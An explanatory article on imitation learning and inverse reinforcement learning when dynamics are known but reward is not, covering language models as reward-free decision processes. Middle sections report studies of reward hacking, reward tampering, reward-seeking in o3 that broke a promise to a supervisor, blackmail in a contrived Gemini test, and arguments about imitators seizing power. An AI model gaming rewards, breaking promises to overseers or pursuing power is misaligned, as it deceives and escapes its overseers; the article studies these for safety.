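# Learning from an expert when the dynamics are known and the reward is not

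## What the learner is given and what is missing

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are machine-learning methods for teaching a program to act from recorded examples of an expert, without a score that separates good behaviour from bad. Imitation learning turns the examples into a way of acting, while IRL looks for a score that would explain what the expert did. Engineers have applied these methods to driving, robot control, helicopter flight and games, and more recently to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

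Learning from an expert is usually compared with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, typically by trial and error. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the central aim of reinforcement learning as finding, from noisy data and without an accurate description of the environment, a strategy that collects close to the most reward possible over the long run. Learning from an expert, by contrast, often starts with a program that can compute or simulate the results of its actions but has not been told which results to prefer.

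### The decision process, part by part

Researchers write both problems down as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of successive choices in a world that responds to them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R). Highway driving, their own example, shows what each letter stands for:

- S is the set of states. For a driver, a state would hold the car's lane and speed and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. It has to include everything from the past that still matters, because what happens next depends only on the current state and action. That is the "Markov" part.
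- A is the set of actions, such as braking, accelerating or changing lane.
- T holds the transition probabilities, also called the dynamics: for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state. Braking hard with a lorry close behind might mean a 97% chance of slowing down safely and a 3% chance of a collision.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
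- D is the distribution of starting states, say an entry ramp in light or heavy traffic.
- R is the reward, a number for how good it is to be in each state. Some authors let it depend on the action and the next state as well, which makes little difference.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; for a driver, it is roughly a driving style. One run of a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. The value of the policy is its expected return, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], averaged over the starting state, the traffic and the policy's random choices.

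In an invented example, a road is three steps long and γ = 0.9. A cautious driver earns 0.8 at every step, so cautious driving has a value of 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), about 2.17. A fast driver earns 1 at every step, except that one run in ten ends in a crash at the third step, with a reward of −10. A fast run returns 2.71 without a crash and 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2 with one. Fast driving therefore has a value of 0.9 × 2.71 + 0.1 × (−6.2), about 1.82, which is lower than the value of cautious driving.

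The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a run. Many authors fix H and don't discount rewards, while Abbeel and Ng use infinite runs and discount rewards by a factor γ per step. The two conventions differ little in practice. If every reward has absolute value at most 1, cutting a run off after H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps changes its discounted return by at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is about 917 steps.

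A demonstration is a recorded run of the expert, without rewards. Abbeel and Ng need only the sequence of states (where the car went). In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) work mainly with demonstrations that also contain the actions (what the driver did with the wheel and pedals). The expert need not be good at the task in either case. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, but not that the expert succeeds.

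### Taking the reward out

Removing the reward from an MDP leaves the tuple (S, A, T, γ, D), which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R, meaning "MDP without R". The tuple includes the discount factor γ, so the learner knows how the expert weighs early results against late ones but not which results the expert considers good. Adding a reward function, even a guessed one, gives an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms can solve, and Abbeel and Ng's method depends on this.

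Knowing the dynamics but not the reward is unusual in this field. *AI Planning* (2024), a survey, sorts problems into five levels by how much access the agent has to its MDP. At the first level, the agent has a single run, in which it observes states and rewards. At the second it can restart after each run, at the third it can sample transitions from a simulator, and at the fourth it has direct access to both dynamics and reward. The fifth adds structure that the agent can exploit. No level gives the agent the dynamics without the reward. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) remark in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that access to the reward usually follows access to the transitions. In an MDP\R, the learner has access to the transitions but not to the reward.

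A reward that the learner does not know in advance is different from one that it never observes. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) defines a "Known Transition" setting in which the agent has the whole transition function and only the reward is unknown. That agent can still visit a state and observe its reward. In an MDP\R, the learner never observes a reward. However long it drove on a simulated motorway, it would collect no evidence about whether crashes are bad, so it needs the expert.

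### Which problem supplies what

The table lists what the learner receives in six related problems. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. In learning from preferences, it learns from a judge's comparisons between pairs of results.

| Problem | Dynamics | Reward | Demonstrations | Right to query the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, as explicit probabilities or a simulator | Yes | No | No |
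| Standard reinforcement learning | Usually not; the learner acts and sees what follows | Yes, observed after its actions | No | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No, only logged transitions | Yes, usually in the log | Logged runs, not necessarily an expert's | No |
| Imitation learning | Anything from nothing to the full probabilities | No | Yes | In some versions |
| IRL | Usually at least the chance to act and observe | No, the learner infers one | Yes | Rarely |
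| Learning from preferences | Usually the chance to produce runs of its own | No, the verdicts stand in for it | No, comparisons instead | No, the judge compares and does not demonstrate |

Planning starts with both the dynamics and the reward. As Abbeel and Ng point out, these together determine the optimal policy, so the planner only has to compute it. A standard reinforcement learner receives rewards but usually has to discover the dynamics or manage without describing them. Newcomers often get the first two rows wrong because the definition of an MDP lists dynamics and reward side by side, which suggests that a reinforcement learner is given both. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction, noting that people typically use reinforcement learning when the transitions are unknown and imitation when a reward is hard to specify.

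Some well-known systems don't fit the usual division between planning and reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had the rules of the game and so could look ahead from any position, yet most people call it reinforcement learning. Moerland and colleagues classify such systems by what they store. They call a method planning if it computes a temporary solution for the current situation, and reinforcement learning if it keeps a permanent solution covering all states. They call the latter "model-based" if it also uses a model of the dynamics.

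The rows for offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning are also similar, since both start from recorded behaviour, but only offline reinforcement learning includes rewards. A log with rewards can come from mediocre drivers, because the learner can use the rewards to tell which stretches went well. Without rewards, the learner has to assume the driving was good.

### Three strengths of "known"

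Much of the literature on learning from experts says that the dynamics are "known", and authors mean at least three different things by it.

The strongest form of known dynamics is an explicit transition rule, which gives the probability of every next state. In the "known-transition" setting defined by Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner has the exact transition functions and the exact distribution of starting states. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the same phrase for access to the transition model. With such a rule, a learner can calculate the crash risk of fast driving.

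A simulator gives the learner less information than the transition probabilities themselves. Given a state and an action, it returns one next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities, so the learner has to estimate those probabilities from repeated runs. A thousand runs would put the one-in-ten crash risk at 10%, give or take about one percentage point, which is good enough, but a crash that happens once in a million runs would probably not turn up. Simulators also differ in where they can start. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a global simulator, or generative model, which can start from any state, from a local one, which can return only to states the learner has already come across.

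Permission to act in the real environment without seeing rewards is the weakest of the three. The learner can brake and see what the lorry behind does. It cannot then go back and accelerate instead, although it may be able to start a new run.

Moerland and colleagues put these forms of access in the same order because each stronger form can replace the weaker ones. Anyone with the probabilities can draw samples from them, and anyone with a simulator can choose to run it only forwards. The stronger forms are also typically harder to obtain, from real interaction, which is available by definition, to explicit probabilities. By their account, "known model" normally covers anything the learner can query in any order, which includes simulators but excludes real interaction.

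Other authors are looser about what counts as known dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues prove their results for exact transition functions but motivate the setting with robotics, where the learner has "accurate models / simulators". Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, list the dynamics of Atari games and robotics tasks as unknown in one table, but in another they list reinforcement learning in general as having a dynamics model. By this they mean that the learner can run its current policy and see what happens. Chen and colleagues use "model" for transitions and rewards together, so a "known model" in their sense would include the missing reward. Because these meanings differ, a theorem that assumes explicit transition probabilities does not necessarily apply to a robot that can only try actions and observe the results.

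Being able to ask the expert questions is separate from having a simulator. A learner may have a perfect simulator but only recorded demonstrations, or it may have an expert it can ask but no simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues use the term "active setting" for the case where the learner can ask, while acting, what the expert would do in the state it has just reached. Sun and van der Schaar list this as an additional assumption behind DAgger, a well-known imitation algorithm that collects the expert's answers on the learner's own runs.

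### Text as a process with known dynamics

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as an MDP\R, a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The starting states follow the distribution of prompts that people send. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. Once the text contains the end marker, it no longer changes.

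Their example starts with the words "The color of the sky", followed by two empty slots, with a limit of two new tokens. The model picks "is", and the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is" and one empty slot. The model then picks "blue", which fills the last slot and ends the run. If it had picked "green", the resulting text would have been just as certain. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same translation in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, and add that all the randomness now comes from the policy.

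No table could list these transitions, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10³² different texts of just seven tokens. But the rule for appending a token a to a text s fits in one line. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) defines it as f(s, a) = s|a, in a tuple that has no reward. A program can also return to any earlier point in a text and try another continuation. Text generation therefore offers explicit dynamics, a perfect simulator and practice that requires only computation, whereas motorway driving does not offer all three.

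This holds within a single reply. Once a user answers, or the model calls a search engine and reads the results, the state also contains words the model did not choose, and appending the model's own tokens does not predict those words.

The process of writing does not supply a reward, since nothing in the act of adding "blue" makes it better than "green". Even choosing the discount factor involves a judgement. Sun and van der Schaar observe that with γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct one of 300, while a smaller γ favours the short one. Yang and colleagues describe rewards that a fixed rule computes, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against its tests. Where such a check exists, writing text is an MDP with its reward in place, so Sun and van der Schaar's claim that the reward has to come from data even in mathematics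 is too strong as a general rule. A summary, a piece of advice or a condolence letter has no such check, so the label MDP\R fits.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object in *RL in Name Only?* that the sequence of steps is an illusion when, as is common, a text gets one reward at the end, spread evenly over its tokens. They argue that the process then reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with a single choice, where the prompt is the situation, the whole reply is the action, and one payoff follows. In their experiments on arithmetic and number puzzles, repeated supervised training on replies that a checker had labelled right or wrong did about as well as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

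If a language model's whole reply is one action, there are hardly any dynamics to know. But this simplification comes partly from how people assign the reward, and in an MDP\R no reward has been assigned yet. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows that learning from human examples leaves this choice open. The learner can compare itself with the human token by token, which yields a reward at every step, or compare complete replies, as the paper's PARED method does, which yields one reward per reply.

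### Prediction without ranking

Without a reward, a learner with known dynamics can predict what will happen but not which outcome is better. In the road example, it knows that fast driving ends in a crash one time in ten. Caution came out ahead only because a crash had a reward of −10. If that reward were −2, fast driving would be worth about 2.47 and caution about 2.17, with every transition probability unchanged. Fast driving is better whenever the crash reward is above about −5.7. Simulation can't show whether the expert's own crash reward is above or below that figure, but the expert's driving may.

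The robot planner in *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) shows what a learner can do once it has a way to rank outcomes. A video model predicts the result of each candidate movement, and a separate model that reads images and text picks the best predicted result. Without the second model, the robot would have accurate predictions but no way to choose among them.

Their theory compares the two kinds of learner when many tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, and each learner gets K training runs in all. A planner that knows every task's reward but must learn the dynamics falls short of the best policy by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is some set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least of the order of H × (number of states) × (number of tasks) / K, up to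 a ceiling of order H. The difference arises because the planner can use each observed transition on every task, whereas an expert action helps the imitator only on the task it came from.

The advantage appears only when the number of tasks exceeds about H⁴ times the number of states times the number of actions, divided by the acceptable shortfall. It also depends on having the rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that a planner that has to estimate each task's reward separately incurs the same penalty as the imitator.

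## When to learn from an expert instead of writing a reward

A designer with an MDP\R can write the missing reward by hand or collect demonstrations. Writing the reward can be harder than it looks. Abbeel and Ng found it hard even for driving, which they did every day. A driver weighs a safe following distance, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward needs a number for how much each of these matters. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not think they could choose those numbers with confidence. They could state the goal in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but no algorithm can compute that from the positions of cars.

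According to Abbeel and Ng, engineers adjust the numbers in a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They base this on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots. This evidence shows that the problem is familiar, but not how common it is.

### Two drives and one weight

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A simulator predicts that a cautious drive takes 30 minutes with 0.1 close passes on average, and that a brisk drive takes 25 minutes with 1. The designer writes

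reward = −(minutes) − w × (close passes),

where w is the number of minutes it is worth spending to avoid one close pass. The cautious drive scores −30 − 0.1w and the brisk one −25 − w, so caution wins only if 0.9w is more than 5, which means w above about 5.6.

A designer who writes w = 5 gets scores of −30.5 for the cautious drive and −30 for the brisk one, so the car drives briskly. If the true w is 20, the cautious drive is worth −32 and the brisk one −45, so the designer's mistake loses 13 units per trip. The direction of the error in w matters more than its size, because any w above 5.6, even 500, would have produced the cautious drive on this road.

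One cautious demonstration is enough to choose between the two drives without anyone specifying w. Because the learner knows the dynamics, it can work out that the expert's style takes five minutes longer and avoids 0.9 close passes. If the expert picked the better drive, the learner can infer only that w is above 5.6. On another road, where caution takes 20 extra minutes to avoid the same 0.9 close passes, the cautious drive is better only if w exceeds 22.2. If w is actually 20, the brisk drive is better there by 2 units, and a learner that had only learned to "drive cautiously" would choose wrongly. A brisk demonstration on the second road would place w between 5.6 and 22.2. More demonstrations would narrow the range, though inferred rewards usually stay ambiguous to some degree.

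Adjusting the reward by hand has the same weakness. A designer who dislikes the brisk drive might raise w to 6, see the car slow down, and probably stop adjusting. On a road where driving cautiously takes nine minutes longer, that car drives briskly again and loses 9 units. The designer could already recognise good driving, and a demonstration records that knowledge more directly than repeated guesses at w.

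A designer who uses demonstrations still has to specify part of the reward. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the designer chooses the measurable features, such as collisions and lane position, and the learner looks only for their weights. If the designer left out close passes, the expert's choice of the slower drive would look like a preference for long journeys. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards, whether written by a person or learned by a program, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. The penalty for a close pass, for example, stands in for the risk of injury, since the pass itself hurts nobody. If the simulator counts only passes within a metre, a car can go by at 1.01 metres and full speed without a penalty.

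### Optimising a faulty reward

A wrong weight does limited damage when there are only two drives to choose from, but a learner that searches a very large set of behaviours may find one the designer never considered. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The learner went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

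Cohen, Bengio and colleagues measured a similar failure in the language model Mixtral in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025). Mixtral wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of it wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. A kind and helpful teacher ought to do well.

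The researchers also limited how far the teacher could move away from the original Mixtral. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a trained policy π and a base policy β is

KL(π‖β) = E[log π(actions) − log β(actions)],

averaged over what π itself does. Actions that β considers very unlikely cost a lot. The teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 units (nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for the whole conversation.

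The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The teacher with 20 units also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the length limit. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model the better teacher 88.7% of the time against the teacher with 20 units and 84.7% against the one with 10. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, and each result rests on three training runs, but silence is clearly a poor answer to "I didn't want to bother you."

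Optimising a faulty reward can help at first. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with a "real" reward and a simpler imitation of it. As the learner optimised the imitation, the real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve. It is hard to know when to stop, because a designer who could measure the real reward would not need the imitation. Loopholes can also be easy to find. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four environments with built-in flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it assessed itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

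### Learning to pursue the score

Training on a score may also change what a model aims at, which is harder to see than a boat going in circles. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking (taking unintended actions that score well) from reward-seeking (working out what would score well and doing it). The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A programming model that could fake its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its code is fine, but it loses its reason to write honest code once it concludes that nobody is checking.

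Watching such a model at work reveals little, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing Python code) while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second set reverses the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

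grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the other party prefers them).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero. The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a model that reads about them in its instructions may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test.

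They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

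*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested its measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fits its makers' view that it had learned the habit less strongly.

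The o3 result covers a single training run, and the effect's strength varied between evaluations. vigji (2026) tried to repeat it in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. So training on a score can teach a model to pursue the score, but it doesn't always.

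*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that suits one kind of puzzle gets no reward in the next environment, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the paper's toy model, even a very rare habit of reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Differences in training diversity might explain why o3 and Olmo 3 turned out differently, though this is a guess. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which may eventually allow measurements to replace such guesses.

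A learner that optimises a reward inferred from demonstrations can exploit errors in that reward, just as it can exploit errors in one a person wrote. Only methods that never optimise a reward, such as behaviour cloning (predicting the expert's action from the state), avoid this problem altogether.

### Results that a program can check

Writing a reward makes most sense where a program can check the result. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a game has a winner, and software passes or fails its tests. The designer doesn't have to guess a weight like w. Checking an answer is also usually much easier than finding one, so a learner can make thousands of attempts in the time an expert needs to demonstrate a few.

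The larger advantage of learning from a reward is that the learner can surpass the expert. An imitator is scored on how closely it matches the expert's actions, so a better move counts as an error. A reward for winning counts every win, even one reached by moves no expert has played. AlphaZero trained without human games and became stronger than any human player. Some methods that learn from an expert can also surpass the expert, but they need more than the recorded actions.

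A more recent example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. It learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning. Its reward came from fixed rules that checked mathematical answers and tested programs. The model's first-attempt success rate on problems from a hard American school competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. DeepSeek left out the worked examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. It avoided learned reward models because it had found them open to exploitation in large training runs.

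Imitation still contributed, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. A reward for correct answers gives no guidance until the learner gets some answers right. At a success rate of 15.6%, sixteen attempts at a problem contain two or three correct ones on average, which is plenty to learn from. At one in a million, nearly every batch would contain only failures, and the reward would not distinguish between them. Demonstrations are often the easiest way to raise the success rate enough for the learner to improve from the reward.

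Computing a reward exactly removes the guesswork about weights, but the designer still has to ask whether the reward leaves anything out. If twenty tests decide whether a sorting program is correct, a program that only stores the twenty expected answers passes all of them but can't sort any other list. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it confirms only the formal statement it receives, and someone has to make sure that statement is the one people care about. The promise-breaking o3 had also trained on checkable tasks.

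### Whether imitation is safer

Many people's first argument for imitation is safety, and it is a good argument. A learner that copies an expert does not look for errors in a score, and if it copies well, it stays close to behavior people have already observed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, grants this point in *Against mimicry*, despite the title. He considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. It is easy to see that such a system would not hatch a plan to take over the world unless its user would.

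Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take this argument furthest. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They then answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over for its own ends.

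One of the six, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore settle on the first, and the best possible way might include seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner's explanation has to fit all of its data. Even people's most careful work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result, and a program clever enough to take over the world could tell the two apart.

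Another argument supposes that a planner with its own goals arises inside the network, predicts human behaviour faithfully during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and acts on its goals later. Cohen and Hutter raise two objections. First, the data gives the planner no reason to consider a world that continues after the current prediction. Second, the network must already contain a part that works out what a human would do, so the planner's only useful job during training is to pass that answer on, and training should replace the planner with something simpler. They concede that the second objection is not conclusive.

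Their basic argument also has a gap. No dataset records what people do with overwhelming power, because nobody has had it, and some people might well use it to rule over everyone else. An imitator with no more than human abilities would never have that much power, but one with much greater abilities would face situations its examples don't cover, where "what a human would do" no longer has a clear answer. The claim is also only about extinction, so a car that poses no threat to humanity as a whole could still drive as badly as the worst driver it learned from.

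A learner can pick up an expert's bad behaviour even when people try to filter it out of the training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined versions of Google's Gemini trained by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on text, here with another model as the expert. These versions showed negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting the examples that seemed responsible often worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model answer them removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. Choosing a better expert may therefore be more effective than filtering a bad one's examples. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining examples cause the model to learn the behaviour.

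Demonstrations also leave out situations that the expert never met. A recording of careful motorway driving contains little about skidding, because careful drivers seldom skid. In such situations the imitator has to guess, and its guess may not resemble anything the expert would do. Reinforcement learning does not reliably solve this problem. Its agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training conditions, as Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features of the environment drove the agents' behaviour. Unfamiliar situations are a reason to collect more varied data or keep a person available, whichever method the designer picks.

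Christiano's main objection to imitation is that the robot may not be able to do what the expert does. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking three seconds, and knocks them over in the other 5%. The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks, which it can do, but only in ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot imitates best, under several natural definitions, by failing every time. Under a KL penalty, for example, a robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of log(1/0.05), about 3. If it ever succeeds slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing so.

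Christiano disagrees with Cohen and Hutter less than it seems, because they assume an imitator good enough to pass for human, while he expects realistic systems to fall short of that in any rich domain. A weak imitator's safety depends on how it falls short, which "copy the expert" does not specify. Christiano suggests going back to maximising a score, either a reward inferred from the expert or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced what the person meant to do, but either one can be wrong. To get beyond human abilities, he also suggests recording people who work with AI assistance and training the next system on those records.

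### Reinforcement learning tied to an imitator

A common compromise is to train an imitator on a reward and penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour. The silent teacher was an attempt at this, and Cohen and colleagues explain why the penalty did not prevent the silence.

The penalty measures distance from the imitator, which may be close to the expert and still allow actions the expert never takes. Suppose an expert never crosses a solid line, and an imitator trained on limited data crosses it 1% of the time. The imitator is still an excellent copy, since KL(expert‖imitator) is only about 0.01. A learner that matches the imitator exactly receives no penalty, even though KL(learner‖expert) is infinite because the learner sometimes crosses the line and the expert never does.

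In new situations the gap can become much wider. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Each explanation has a variant that makes identical predictions until some event first occurs, and then predicts actions that pursue the reward. If the variant needs 20 more bits of program, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The data can't reduce this ratio before the event, because the two have made the same predictions. The learner can therefore switch to pursuing the reward after the event for a one-off penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. Twenty bits is unrealistically short, but the real penalty wouldn't grow with time either. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues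 prove that these run out extremely slowly.

This theory concerns an ideal that no computer can run, but the experiment showed the same pattern. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few replies, and staying silent afterwards used almost none. A difference of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like that. The learner was therefore probably further from real people than its budget suggested. An imitator on its own would rarely produce such a conversation, but optimisation searches for it. This is why Cohen can consistently defend imitators on their own and distrust them as a constraint on reinforcement learning.

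The proposed remedy is an imitator that can ask the expert what to do. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Where the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the expert with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the expert does, so any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the expert. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced this imitator and proved a bound on how likely it makes events that would be unlikely under the expert. Nobody has a practical version yet, and a person has to be available to answer, though less and less often.

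### Choosing between a reward and an expert

- Write a reward if a program can check the whole result, as with a formal proof or a game. Use demonstrations to get the learner to its first successes.
- If the check covers only part of what matters, as software tests do, keep some tests out of training and inspect how the learner passes the rest.
- Learn from an expert if people can do the task well but can't put numbers on the trade-offs. Record them on tasks where the trade-offs differ, because one cautious drive leaves most values of w open.
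- If the expert also does things that the learner must not copy, look for another expert before relying on a filter.
- When the learner's abilities differ from the expert's, compare results rather than actions, or it may learn to knock over the blocks.
- For rare situations where a mistake would be serious, arrange for the learner to stop and ask, whether it learned from a reward or from an expert.

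## What it can mean to act like the expert

Anyone designing a program to learn from an expert has to decide what the program should match: the expert's actions, the runs that follow from them, the time spent in each state, a few measured totals, the return, or the reward behind the behaviour. A program can match the expert perfectly on one of these and fail completely on another.

Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the same town, and each takes 3 steps and passes one toll. The expert always goes left and the learner always goes right. If the true reward is −2 per toll and −1 per step, both score −5, so the learner does as well as the expert without ever taking the same road. Now suppose the right-hand route also passes a school, which adds −4 to the reward, but schools aren't among the things being measured. The learner still matches the expert on tolls and steps, but it scores −9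 while the expert scores −5.

A learner cannot simply repeat a recorded drive because, as Abbeel and Ng point out, the traffic is different every time. We therefore have to compare the learner's policy with the expert's, which means comparing probabilities.

### Actions and whole runs

The most direct standard counts how often the learner would act differently in the expert's situation. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the error as

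L = (1/H) Σₕ P_E[π(sₕ) ≠ π_E(sₕ)],

where π is the learner's policy, π_E is the expert's, and P_E means that the states come from the expert's runs. L is the share of steps at which the two disagree. In the two-routes example it is only 1/3, because on the left-hand road the learner would drive on just as the expert does. But that one step decides everything after it, and the two never produce the same run. In general, an error of L per step can put a disagreement into as many as H × L of the runs, so 0.1% per step over 100 steps can affect up to 10% of them.

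Counting disagreements is a poor way to judge a learner when the expert's choices vary. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) describes a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. Suppose one client wants plenty of vegetarian options on two nights out of three, at random. A perfect copy of the agent, which makes its own random choices, agrees with the agent on 5/9 of the nights. A learner that always picks a vegetarian place agrees on 6/9, so it scores higher by this count. But a client in the example quits once some other pattern explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right one. Each vegetarian recommendation favours "always vegetarian" by a factor of 1.5, and 1.5¹² is about 130, so the client leaves this learner after at most 12 recommendations.

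A standard for such experts has to compare probabilities. Write P_E(τ) for the chance that the expert produces the run τ, and P_π(τ) for the learner's chance of producing it. Three distances between them are common:

- Total variation, TV = ½ Σ |P_E(τ) − P_π(τ)|, runs from 0 to 1. It is the most by which the two can differ in the probability of any event.
- The squared Hellinger distance, Hel² = Σ (√P_E(τ) − √P_π(τ))², runs from 0 to 2.
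- The KL divergence, KL(P_E‖P_π) = Σ P_E(τ) log(P_E(τ)/P_π(τ)), runs from 0 to infinity.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure imitation by the Hellinger and KL distances between whole runs. Hel² is never larger than KL, and TV is never larger than Hel, so a small KL makes the other two small, but KL can be large even when TV is small. If an expert pulls onto the hard shoulder for an ambulance in one run out of 1,000, and the learner never does but otherwise drives the same way, TV is 0.001 and KL(P_E‖P_π) is infinite.

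These distances involve the dynamics less than it might seem. The probability of a run is the chance of its starting state, times the chance of each action, times the chance of each transition. The starting states and transitions are the same for both drivers, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving

KL(P_E‖P_π) = E_E[Σₜ log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

A learner that matches the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits therefore produces the same distribution of runs as the expert. Behaviour cloning usually trains on the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s), because its expected value equals this divergence up to a constant.

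Similar runs also mean similar returns. If every return G(τ) lies between 0 and R, the value gap is Σ (P_E(τ) − P_π(τ)) G(τ). In the worst case, every run that the expert makes more likely returns R and every other run returns 0. The extra probability on the expert's side adds up to TV, so

|value of expert − value of learner| ≤ R × TV.

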